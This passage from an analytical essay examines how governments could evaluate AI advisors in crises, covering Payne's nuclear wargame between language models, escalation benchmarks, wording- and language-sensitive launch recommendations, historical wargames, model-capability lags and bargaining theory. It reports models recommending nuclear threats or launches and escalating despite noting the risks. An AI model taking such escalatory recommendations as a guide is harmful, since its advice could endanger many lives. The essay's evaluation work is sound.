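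The overall ranking therefore depends on the designer's mix of scenarios. If the percentages in the table were exact and a share *w* of a ministry's future crises had deadlines, Claude would win 1 − 0.67*w* of its games and GPT-5.2 would win 0.75*w*. Claude would come out ahead unless more than about 71% of crises had deadlines, and no ministry knows what its share will be.

### What the game counted as a win

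Win rates also depend on what the rules reward. In Payne's game, the more escalatory move gains ground, and mutual destruction happens only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A player can therefore attack the enemy's cities and win the game. An advisor that recommended giving up some territory to avoid a nuclear war would lose, although many governments would prefer its advice.

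This complicates one of the study's most striking findings, that no model picked a concession in about 650 choices. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating choice any model made was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 7% of all moves. Payne calls this pattern "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training makes models able to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

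The rules may be a simpler explanation. A concession always loses ground to an opponent who does not make one, and the prompts warn that a player who backs down will lose its allies or its regime. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Payne's game does not reward a settlement like that. A tester could check which explanation is right by rerunning the game under rules that sometimes make a concession the best move.

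Accidents also distort the results. Whenever a player makes a nuclear-level move, the game has a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that is one to three steps higher on the ladder. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that these accidents only escalate. They happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and turned lesser moves by GPT-5.2 into two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. Payne describes both games as annihilations of Gemini, so accidents contributed to two of GPT-5.2's six wins under a deadline, though it might have won them anyway.

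The headline figures need the same care. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's own summary, reports that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. The paper also gives 95% as the share of games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. A 20-turn game counts the same in that figure whether it had one strike or ten. According to the critique, even the most aggressive model made such moves in at most 11% of its turns.

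Even under ideal rules, a win rate is an inefficient measure. Showing reliably that a player wins 60% of its games rather than 50% would take about 190 independent games. Payne's tournament had 18 games between different models.

### Forecasting the opponent's next move

The forecasts are better evidence, because each one can be checked against the move the opponent then made. The tournament produced about 650 of them.

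| Model | Average error (points on the ladder) | Typical direction | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 points too high | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 points too low | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 points too high | 8% |

Payne attributes these errors to the open-ended games, but the table that lists them covers the whole tournament, and its counts add up to about two forecasts per turn for all 329 turns.

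Wargames can show a ministry the direction of an advisor's errors. GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be more restrained than they were, while Gemini expected its opponents to be more aggressive. Underestimating an opponent's aggression could leave a country unprepared for an attack, and overestimating it could provoke a needless confrontation.

The size of the error is harder to interpret. A formal diplomatic protest scores 3 points and all-out conventional war scores 100, so mistaking one for the other is an error of 97 points, the same as GPT-5.2's average error. Mistaking a final nuclear warning (950) for an attack on cities (1000) is an error of only 50 points, and Payne counts a forecast within 50 points as accurate.

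The models also faced different opponents. GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling (125 on the ladder). That game supplied about 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 forecasts. If its average error there was 30 points, its average in the other games was about 124, which would put it much closer to Gemini than to Claude.

An average can also hide the most important error. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but it forecast only a nuclear demonstration (250 on the ladder). GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities (850) and won. Claude's forecast was 600 points too low on the turn that decided the game. In a different game, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's record of empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still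 forecast another threat.

### Knowing a weakness without correcting it

In Payne's reflection step, the models also assess themselves. These self-assessments seem a weak basis for judging an advisor, because they had little visible effect on conduct. Playing against itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened the opponent's cities on the same turn. GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness of uncertainty had not improved its predictions, and it went on making the same mistake in the open-ended games.

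Payne supports this with quotations but does not report how closely the self-ratings tracked the measured errors. The quotations still give officials reason to be wary of trusting an advisor more because it admits its limits. A ministry can check whether an advisor's forecasts are worse on turns when it reports low confidence. If they are no worse, the ministry has no reason to trust the advisor more for such admissions.

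### One decision at a time

Long games are expensive and hard to compare, so other researchers ask models about single decisions. Their methods draw on two studies from 2024. According to Elbaum and Panter, Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Developers have since replaced those models, so the findings are weak evidence about today's advisors.

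The CSIS benchmark has 100 scenarios on each of four topics: escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers wrote the scenarios for an unnamed "Actor A" and then substituted real countries, which gave 66,473 answers in all. The models differed greatly in how readily they recommended force. The two models that CSIS highlights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama model, both recommended escalation more readily to France and Britain than to the other countries shown.

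In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published a nuclear version, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, again substituted real states into them, and asked eight models each of the resulting 9,514 questions five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. The share of answers that recommended either threatening or using them ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM.

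The scenarios have no right answers, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so neither 8% nor 23% is better. The benchmark can measure consistency. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. In 24% of cases, a model gave a nuclear recommendation in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent model, giving 78% of its nuclear recommendations on questions where it also gave non-nuclear ones.

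Suppose an advisor recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a certain question. An official who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation. Asking five times reduces the chance to 33% (0.8⁵), and it takes 14 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the recommendation appears 2% of the time, it takes about 150 queries. A ministry would need decades to observe 150 independent crises, but it can ask a model the same question 150 times in an afternoon.

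Consistency does not make advice good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of answers. A model's record on one subject also did not predict its record on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it advised against joining arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven.

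Models may reasonably give different advice to different states. Across the eight models, nuclear recommendations made up 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use in its doctrine, and models that advised China often cited China's no-first-use policy. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling such differences bias, because nobody has defined what a neutral answer would be.

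The multiple-choice format also leaves out much of what a good advisor does. When Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met, which the original options did not allow.

### Answers that change with the wording

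*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether changing only the language could change a recommendation. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a fictional contest for resources. The enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The state was losing in one version, tied in another and winning easily in a third. Each model answered 30 times in each version and language.

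The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch.

| Situation | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing, and only a launch can win | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily, so a launch is unnecessary | 40% | 0% |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Touchent added an instruction to the easy-win version specifying which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Claude recommended a launch 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% of the time when it reasoned in Japanese. In Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs and lost lives, which appear nowhere in the prompt.

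In the same experiment, telling the model to reason in English, which it presumably did anyway, raised the English launch rate from 40% to 93%. The instruction has nothing to do with the crisis, and an engineer might add one like it to an advisor's setup without thinking the change required a new test.

Five of the nine models showed no language effect because they recommended a launch in nearly every condition. Mistral Large 3 recommended one in all its English runs, whether its state was desperate or winning easily. A simple measure of stability would rank it as the best advisor in the study, even though its state's position was the one fact that should have changed its advice.

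GPT-5.2, the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games, recommended a launch in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's test. The two results may be compatible, because Touchent asks for the recommendation in the final round, the enemy cannot strike back, and the model is told that the leadership expects to win. A ministry that read only one of the studies would misjudge how GPT-5.2 behaves.

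Users can also deliberately change a model's tendencies. Elbaum and Panter reran the eight-nation game from 2024 with a small open model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each setting. Every action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and the average score per nation was 6.37. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut this average by 48%. Telling the model to write private notes on de-escalation before it acted cut it by 57% and eliminated nuclear moves. Giving the model a fifty-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

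Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from a single small model, which they chose because they expected it to be hard to control. The result does show that a ministry should test the exact system it will use, including its prompt and settings, because the model on its own may behave very differently.

A lower escalation score does not show that the advice improved. The score counts every step down as progress, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A state that needs to deter an attack could do worse with the calmer advisor. Lowering a model's temperature can also make its answers agree more between runs without making them less sensitive to wording.

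### Have human wargames predicted real wars?

If wargames could predict wars, a win in a good one would be strong evidence of an advisor's skill. The most famous evidence that they can is SIGMA, a series of games that the Pentagon ran between 1962 and 1967 on the growing war in Vietnam. Senior officials took part, including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the games repeatedly ended with North Vietnam unbroken by bombing and the United States stuck in a long, unpopular war, even though the scenarios, rules and players changed. The report on the first game, two years before the United States began bombing, warned that if American troops went in "they will be there for some time".

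Some forecasts from the Vietnam wargames were surprisingly exact. According to the Hoover Institution, the games gave the right dates for the start of the bombing campaign and the landing of Marines at Da Nang. They also indicated that the war might need 500,000 American troops, a level it reached by the end of 1967. In *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a press article in the CIA's archive, a former State Department official describes how a team led by General Earle Wheeler played North Vietnam and answered American pressure by sending more troops south.

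The repeated result is better evidence than the dates, which may have come from officials who already knew the military's plans rather than from the play. But the games were not independent, because they drew on one group of officials with much the same information. A game series that predicted a quagmire in every war would also have been right about Vietnam. To tell foresight from habitual pessimism, a historian would need to count the games that predicted disasters that never happened.

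People at the time judged SIGMA largely by whether they liked its conclusions. It made the CIA's director, John McCone, less confident in bombing, but the air force general Curtis LeMay complained that it gave too little weight to air power. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results ever reached President Johnson. Schneider also cautions against calling a game good because it turned out to be right.

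The other famous case is the series of games that the US Naval War College ran between the world wars, many of them about a war with Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific fleet in the Second World War, said in 1960 that officers had played the war in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks.

Nimitz's remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the officers had played so many versions of the war. Suppose each game had only a 2% chance of resembling the real war. With a hundred games, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did, and people would remember that one. The Hoover Institution's history of the games treats the remark as part of a myth. It argues that the games mattered because they taught a generation of officers to question assumptions and think about new technology such as aircraft. Curry (2020), in *Professional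 wargaming*, finds major errors in many professional wargames that the literature counts as successes.

Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, tested three ways of predicting what the parties decided in eight real conflicts, with different people using each method. Students who relied on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, and experts in game theory 31%. Groups that role-played the conflict together reached the real decision 62% of the time. In later work on nine conflicts, role-playing groups were right 60% of the time, while people who only thought hard about each party's role did slightly better than those using unaided judgement.

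This suggests that interaction adds information that analysis alone misses, and that wargames can have some predictive value. The evidence is still thin. Green's 105 role-played forecasts cover only eight conflicts, so if results for the same conflict had an average correlation of 0.5, the forecasts would carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. The players were also people, not AI systems. A ministry could repeat the test with AI players, but leakage would be a problem, as in any backtest.

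### Scoring an advisor in a game

A ministry that runs wargames should collect forecasts in a form it can score. Payne's models named one expected move and a rough level of confidence, so nobody can calculate their calibration. The ministry could instead ask for a probability for each type of move, such as no force, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. It could then add up the squared gaps between those probabilities and what happened. This is a proper score, and it does not depend on the arbitrary numbers assigned to steps on an escalation ladder.

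The scores should be compared with those of a simple baseline, such as always forecasting that the opponent will repeat its last move. This baseline would be right most of the time in a slow crisis, and an advisor that cannot beat it adds nothing. Payne reports no such comparison. Forecasts from the same game also tend to be right or wrong together. If the average correlation within a game were 0.1, Payne's 650 forecasts would carry about as much information as 160 independent ones, which is still far more than 18 results.

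To test stability, the ministry can write pairs of questions. Some pairs differ only in language, the order of the options or a harmless instruction, and the advice should stay the same. Others differ in a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the enemy can retaliate or whether the state is already winning, and the advice should change. An advisor needs to pass both kinds, because a model that gives one answer to everything, like Mistral Large 3, would pass the first.

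Evaluators should also report results separately for each type of crisis. An average over Payne's games would have hidden how GPT-5.2's behavior changed under a deadline, and a ministry planning for a blockade needs to know how its advisor behaves when an ultimatum is about to expire. The worst result in any type of crisis may matter more than the average, since a government may not get a second chance after following a disastrous recommendation.

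Records of past wargames between people can test an advisor more realistically than games against a language model, because the advisor has to predict human decisions. A defence ministry may have decades of classified transcripts in which officers and diplomats played a rival. It can cut off each transcript before a decision, ask the advisor what the team playing the rival did next, and score the answer immediately. The advisor cannot have read the transcripts in training, and there may be hundreds of decisions to forecast. The test would still measure how well the advisor predicts the ministry's own experts when they imitate a rival, and those experts may have misunderstood the rival.

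## How could a state judge a rival's advisor?

Every test described so far requires putting questions to the advisor and reading its answers. A ministry can do this with its own advisor but usually not with its rival's. It can still see benchmark scores, released models, computing resources, published doctrine, intelligence reports and the rival's conduct in crises. Each of these can make the rival's advisor look better or worse than it is.

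### Benchmark scores

In spring 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results that put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the model in April and placed it about eight months behind, close to OpenAI's GPT-5. Both parties have an interest in the answer, but CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some with unpublished questions.

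CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It then converts each model's ability to a scale on which 400 more points multiply its odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

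A single ability score combines subjects in which the gap between models varies widely. DeepSeek's model came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on translating software between programming languages. CAISI gives equal weight to mathematics, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and hacking, and different weights would produce a different lag. None of the five subjects is forecasting or strategy, so the eight-month lag is only indirect evidence about an advisor.

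Other estimates from 2026 vary widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that until July, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Then the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks". The blog review *On Kimi K3* estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six, and that it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January.

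Some of this variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, so public scores probably overstate the abilities of the models that trail.

A model's measured lag can also grow just because time passes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. An official who saw only the two figures might conclude that Moonshot was falling further behind, when the increase only reflected the 29 days that had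 passed.

Rankings can give yet another impression. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, a different index from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, placed it second among all public models, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Within a few weeks of its release, the model could be described as either second in the world or three months behind.

### Testing a rival's released models

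Open-weight models allow a much better test than published scores. The ministry can download the rival's best public model, run it on its own computers and ask it all the same questions as its own advisor. It could request forecasts about the island, change the wording or the language, and repeat questions to find rare recommendations.

Published government evaluations are narrower, because they mostly serve other purposes. In July, the British and American testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 only for hacking skill, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases its overall estimate on 41 tasks, all about one piece of web-browser software. UK AISI's own study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, warns against drawing conclusions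 about other abilities.

That study also shows how much a lag depends on the task. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models four months older on short hacking tasks. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it only matched one nearly seven months older. The long attack takes more planning, so it is probably closer to strategic work, though UK AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. CAISI placed the model's overall ability about six months behind.

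A test of released weights can understate what the rival has, for several reasons:

- Outsiders may run the model badly. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results, but UK AISI says it made no special effort to get the most from open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly.
- A developer may weaken a model before publishing it. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it, as Maier reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).
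- More training can improve an existing model quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Both use the same base model, and the company attributes all the gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A defence ministry could train the same weights on its own archives.
- Public models may censor subjects that matter. CAISI raised censorship as a concern in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. A model that avoids frank answers about a disputed island would seem a poor advisor on that question, but its government could use a version without the restriction.

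The ministry may not know which model to test. CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, a DeepSeek model the most capable by the following spring, and a Z.ai model by June. The rival's government may have contracts with any of these companies, or with one that publishes nothing. It could also be using an older model, if its agencies buy technology as slowly as the CIA once did.

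### From a public model to an advisor

Even a perfect test of the right model would leave out what a government builds around it. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind forecasting companies' specialised systems. These systems usually combine a general model with a scaffold, a program that guides the model through a long research process using prepared prompts, search tools and rules for handing work to extra copies of the model.

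The six-month figure is Alexander's own, and he gives no calculation for it. Metaculus had earlier estimated that a scaffold improved forecasts as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander noted in July that this estimate was about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it too low. At the rate he gives, 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, nine months of progress equals about eight points. By the same reckoning, only about five points then separated the best AI systems from Metaculus's professional forecasters.

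A scaffold can reverse a comparison between states. Suppose the rival builds its advisor on Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months behind the best American model, and adds a scaffold equivalent to six months of general progress. The ministry uses the American model without a scaffold. Comparing only the public models would put the ministry three months ahead, but its advisor would be about three months behind. If the gap between the public models could be two to eight months and the scaffold could add six to nine, the rival's advisor could be anywhere from two months behind to seven months ahead. This calculation also assumes that months of general progress convert neatly into months of forecasting skill, which nobody has shown.

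The rival's private information is even harder to allow for. Its advisor may have access to intercepted messages, agents' reports and decades of old assessments. Its leaders may also have told it what they intend, which the ministry's advisor can only forecast. Skilled staff can also improve a mediocre system by asking better questions and discarding bad answers, and benchmarking the model would not show whether the rival has such staff.

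The ministry can build a stand-in for the rival's advisor from the best model available to the rival, commercial forecasting software and public sources in the rival's language. It could then run the same tests on the stand-in as on its own advisor. This would give an estimate of what a competent rival could have, which is useful for planning against the worst case but may be far from what the rival actually uses.

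### Computers, doctrine and spies

Satellite photos of data centres, and customs records that may show chip imports, are a fair guide to how many large models a country can train, but a poor guide to how good those models are. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, but Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* placed the smaller model more or less at the frontier on tests of coding agents.

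A shortage of computers is also ambiguous. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. An analyst could read this as a sign of weakness or as a sign that many people wanted the model.

A rival does not need an unusual number of computers to run a good advisor, because an advisor, unlike a public chatbot, has few users. FutureSearch charged Alexander $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. At that price, a ministry that ordered a thousand forecasts a day would spend about $3 million a year.

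Published doctrine describes how a government wants to use AI, or what it wants others to believe about its intentions. The US Department of War's January 2026 memorandum, for example, would show a foreign analyst what the department wants from AI agents but not how accurate they are. Doctrine does give an indirect clue to what a rival's advisor might recommend, because language models learn from it. Models that advised China in the CSIS nuclear benchmark often cited its policy of no first use, so a rival's published doctrine may shape its advisor's recommendations even if the rival's generals no longer believe in it.

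Espionage could supply the best evidence. A state that stole a few dozen of the advisor's forecasts could wait for the outcomes and compute a Brier score. A sample that small might expose gross overconfidence, but it could not reliably distinguish an advisor that correctly assigns 20% from one that assigns 30%. A spy would also tend to see the forecasts that reached senior officials, which are likely to be the most alarming or the most welcome. Stealing the system's prompts and weights would be more valuable, because the state could then run its own tests, though the results might no longer apply once the rival changed the model.

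### Five successes in six crises

A rival's conduct is the hardest evidence for it to hide. Suppose a state with a good advisor succeeds in 70% of its crises and one with a poor advisor succeeds in 50%. The ministry starts with no preference between the two possibilities, then watches the rival succeed in five crises out of six. The ratio of the probabilities is

(0.7⁵ × 0.3) / (0.5⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 3.2

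An impressive record raises the odds that the advisor is good from even to 3.2 to 1, or a probability of about 76%. At these rates, reaching 95% would take about 36 crises on average. The rival would probably go through several versions of its model before even six major crises had occurred.

The 76% accounts for luck in each crisis, but not for military strength or for luck that affects every crisis, such as an opponent distracted by a war elsewhere. In the invented example below, the rival is equally likely to be in a strong or a weak position, and strength adds 30 percentage points to its success rate. The average success rates are still 70% with a good advisor and 50% with a poor one.

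| Rival's position | Advisor | Success rate | Chance of five successes in six | Probability after the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Good | 85% | 40% | 50% |
| Strong | Poor | 65% | 24% | 30% |
| Weak | Good | 55% | 14% | 17% |
| Weak | Poor | 35% | 2% | 3% |

The ministry should now put the chance that the rival has a good advisor at 67% and the chance that the rival is strong at 80%. The record is better evidence of the rival's strength than of the quality of the advice it gets.

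Leaders may also ignore their advisors. If the rival's leader follows the advice only half the time, and the rest of the time does as well as they would with a poor advisor, the probability that the advisor is good falls further, to about 61%. A leader with good instincts could also produce an excellent record while rejecting bad advice.

Outsiders can also misjudge who succeeded. The Soviet Union seemed to have lost the Cuban missile crisis outright, because the American promise to remove its missiles from Turkey was secret. In the simple calculation, if one of the five successes was really a failure, the 76% drops to 58%.

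### Crises that never happen

A state sees a rival's disputes only when they turn into crises. Suppose the rival has ten disputes with its neighbours, and both sides can tell in advance that it would win four and lose four. Whoever expects to lose has good reason to back off early, so only the two disputes with uncertain outcomes are likely to become crises. The rival will win about half of its crises, whether its advisor is good or poor.

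This makes a record of conduct less informative. If selection narrows the success rates to 55% and 50%, five successes in six crises raise a 50% prior only to 59%, and reaching 95% would take roughly 590 crises.

The number of crises is also evidence. Suppose a state with a good advisor averages three crises a decade, because the advisor warns it against its worst ideas, while a state with a poor advisor averages six. If crises arise independently, the chance of six in a decade is about 5% with the good advisor and 16% with the poor one. Six crises would therefore be 3.2 to 1 evidence that the advisor is poor, which cancels the effect of the five successes. But a good advisor might instead find more opportunities worth a confrontation, and then a high count would suggest the advisor is good. The ministry has no reliable way to tell which assumption fits its rival.

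The ministry can recover some of the missing evidence by counting the rival's demands that other states granted without a crisis, since an advisor that knows what a neighbour will quietly concede is doing excellent work. But if the rival's leader drops a plan because the advisor warned against it, the decision leaves no public trace. After five years without a blockade, the ministry could not tell whether the advisor had warned against one, deterrence had worked, or the rival had never been interested.

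### Exaggeration, concealment and resemblance

A rival that wants concessions has reason to exaggerate its ability. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and many Americans feared a "missile gap" until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles. Exaggerating an advisor's accuracy is easier, because satellites can't observe it. A government could publish its advisor's ten best forecasts and leave out a thousand others.

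A rival that plans a surprise would rather hide how good its advisor is. In the Second World War, Britain read many of Germany's coded messages and sent out reconnaissance aircraft to "find" convoys it already knew about, so that the Germans would not suspect their codes. A state with an excellent advisor might likewise accept an occasional avoidable setback. Whether a rival overstates or understates its advisor's ability therefore depends on its plans, which the ministry is trying to discover. A ministry whose own advisor is better also has to decide whether to reveal that.

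When a state stops publishing evaluations of its AI, it is hard for a rival to tell why. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI, the US body that evaluates advanced AI, to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). CAISI still published findings on Chinese models in July and a report on GLM-5.3 on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). By November the centre, since renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader, a budget of $10 million a year and, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), had stopped publishing its research. An analyst in Beijing might see a plan to conceal American strength, while critics in the United States worry that the White House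 could mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry.

The ministry's analysts also make errors, especially by assuming that the rival's system resembles their own. In September 1962, American intelligence judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because analysts thought the move too risky to make sense. An analyst whose own advisor reports probabilities and leaves decisions to commanders may assume that the rival's advisor does too. The assumption is sometimes right, since models from different countries learn from much of the same text. But in Payne's nuclear game, GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed. If the rival has released a model, the ministry can test the assumption by giving that model and its own advisor the same scenarios.

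### What only the owner can see

The table compares the evidence a ministry could hold on each advisor, provided that it keeps good records of its own.

| Evidence | Own advisor | Rival's advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts with probabilities | All of them | A few, if spies obtain them |
| Backtests, consistency checks and wargames | On the exact system | On the rival's public models or a stand-in |
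| Prompts, search tools and private data | Known in full | Mostly guesswork |
| Dates when the model changed | Known to the day | Usually unknown |
| Advice that leaders rejected | In the minutes of meetings | Rarely visible |
| Crises avoided on the advisor's warning | In the files, with the reasons | Almost never visible |

The last two rows matter most for judging advice. If the ministry's advisor gave a planned confrontation a 20% chance of success and the minister cancelled it, the files record the forecast, the decision and the reasons, but not whether the confrontation would have failed. If a rival cancelled a confrontation in the same way, the ministry would usually not know that one had been planned.

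## How do errors in judging advisors lead states to miscalculate?

A ministry that misjudges an advisor will also misjudge the advisor's claims, including those about the ministry's chances in a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard account of how such mistakes can lead to fighting. War destroys lives and resources, so two governments that could foresee the result would both gain by agreeing to it without a war. An explanation of war must therefore show why they failed to agree.

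### The bargaining range

Fearon imagines two players who can either split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each has a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each (0.5 × $100 − $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The settlements that both sides prefer to war make up the bargaining range. But if each player is sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

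The same reasoning works for states A and B. A thinks it would win a war with probability a, and expects the war to cost it c, measured as a share of what is at stake. War is worth a − c to A, so A will accept no smaller share. B thinks A would win with probability b, and expects a cost of d. War is worth 1 − b − d to B, so B will let A have at most b + d. No settlement suits both if a − c is greater than b + d, which means

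a − b > c + d

Suppose state A puts its chance of winning a war at 60%, state B puts A's chance at 45%, and each expects losses from fighting worth 5% of what is in dispute. A insists on at least 55% of it and B offers at most 50%. Their estimates differ by 15 points and their combined expected losses are only 10, so no settlement suits both. If each expected losses of 10%, A would accept 50%, B would offer up to 55%, and they could settle. Disagreement is therefore most dangerous when both sides expect small losses from war.

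The two sides can overestimate their combined chances even when one expects to lose. If A gives itself a 40% chance of winning and B gives itself 75%, the estimates add up to 115%, so the gap is again 15 points. Fearon also points out that there is only one true probability, so a settlement better than war exists even when the two governments can't see it. This assumes that they can divide what is in dispute and that neither is risk-seeking.

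### How trust in an advisor changes the estimate

Suppose A's generals put the chance of victory at 50% and its AI advisor puts it at 70%, and the ministry takes a weighted average of the two. With B still at 45%, the bargaining range disappears once A's estimate passes 55%, which happens when the advisor's weight exceeds 25%. An advisor that deserves a weight of 15% would bring the estimate to 53%. If the ministry gives it a weight of 50% because a backtest overstated its accuracy, the estimate rises to 60%, and A can no longer settle a dispute that it otherwise could have.

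The advisor may also add to a state's strength, because good advice could help it fight better. Suppose both sides would agree on 50% if they ignored their advisors, but each adds a few points because it thinks its own advisor is better. The bargaining range disappears once each adds more than five points.

In the table, B always puts A's chance at 45% and each side expects a cost of 5%. A would estimate its own chance at 50% if it judged both advisors correctly.

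| A's mistake | What A believes as a result | A's estimate | Least A accepts | Settlements that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% | 45% | A gets 45–50% |
| Overrates its own advisor | An exaggerated forecast of victory | 60% | 55% | None |
| Underrates its own advisor | That a sound warning about B is wrong | 60% | 55% | None |
| Underrates B's advisor | That B will plan badly | 60% | 55% | None |
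| Overrates B's advisor | That B will plan brilliantly | 35% | 30% | A gets 30–50% |

The direction of the miscalculation depends on what the advisor forecasts. An overrated advisor that exaggerates every danger would lower A's estimate and lead A to concede too much.

### Overrating one's own advisor: Israel in 1973

An advisor looks better than it is if its backtest leaked information about the outcomes, if it scored best among many candidates partly by luck, or if it has made a long run of correct "no war" forecasts, which even a useless advisor can achieve. Israel's military intelligence in 1973 is a well-documented case of undeserved trust.

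Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the research branch of Israel's Military Intelligence was the only body in the country that assessed intelligence, according to the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974). The branch relied on a theory known as "the conception", which held that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, especially at its airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

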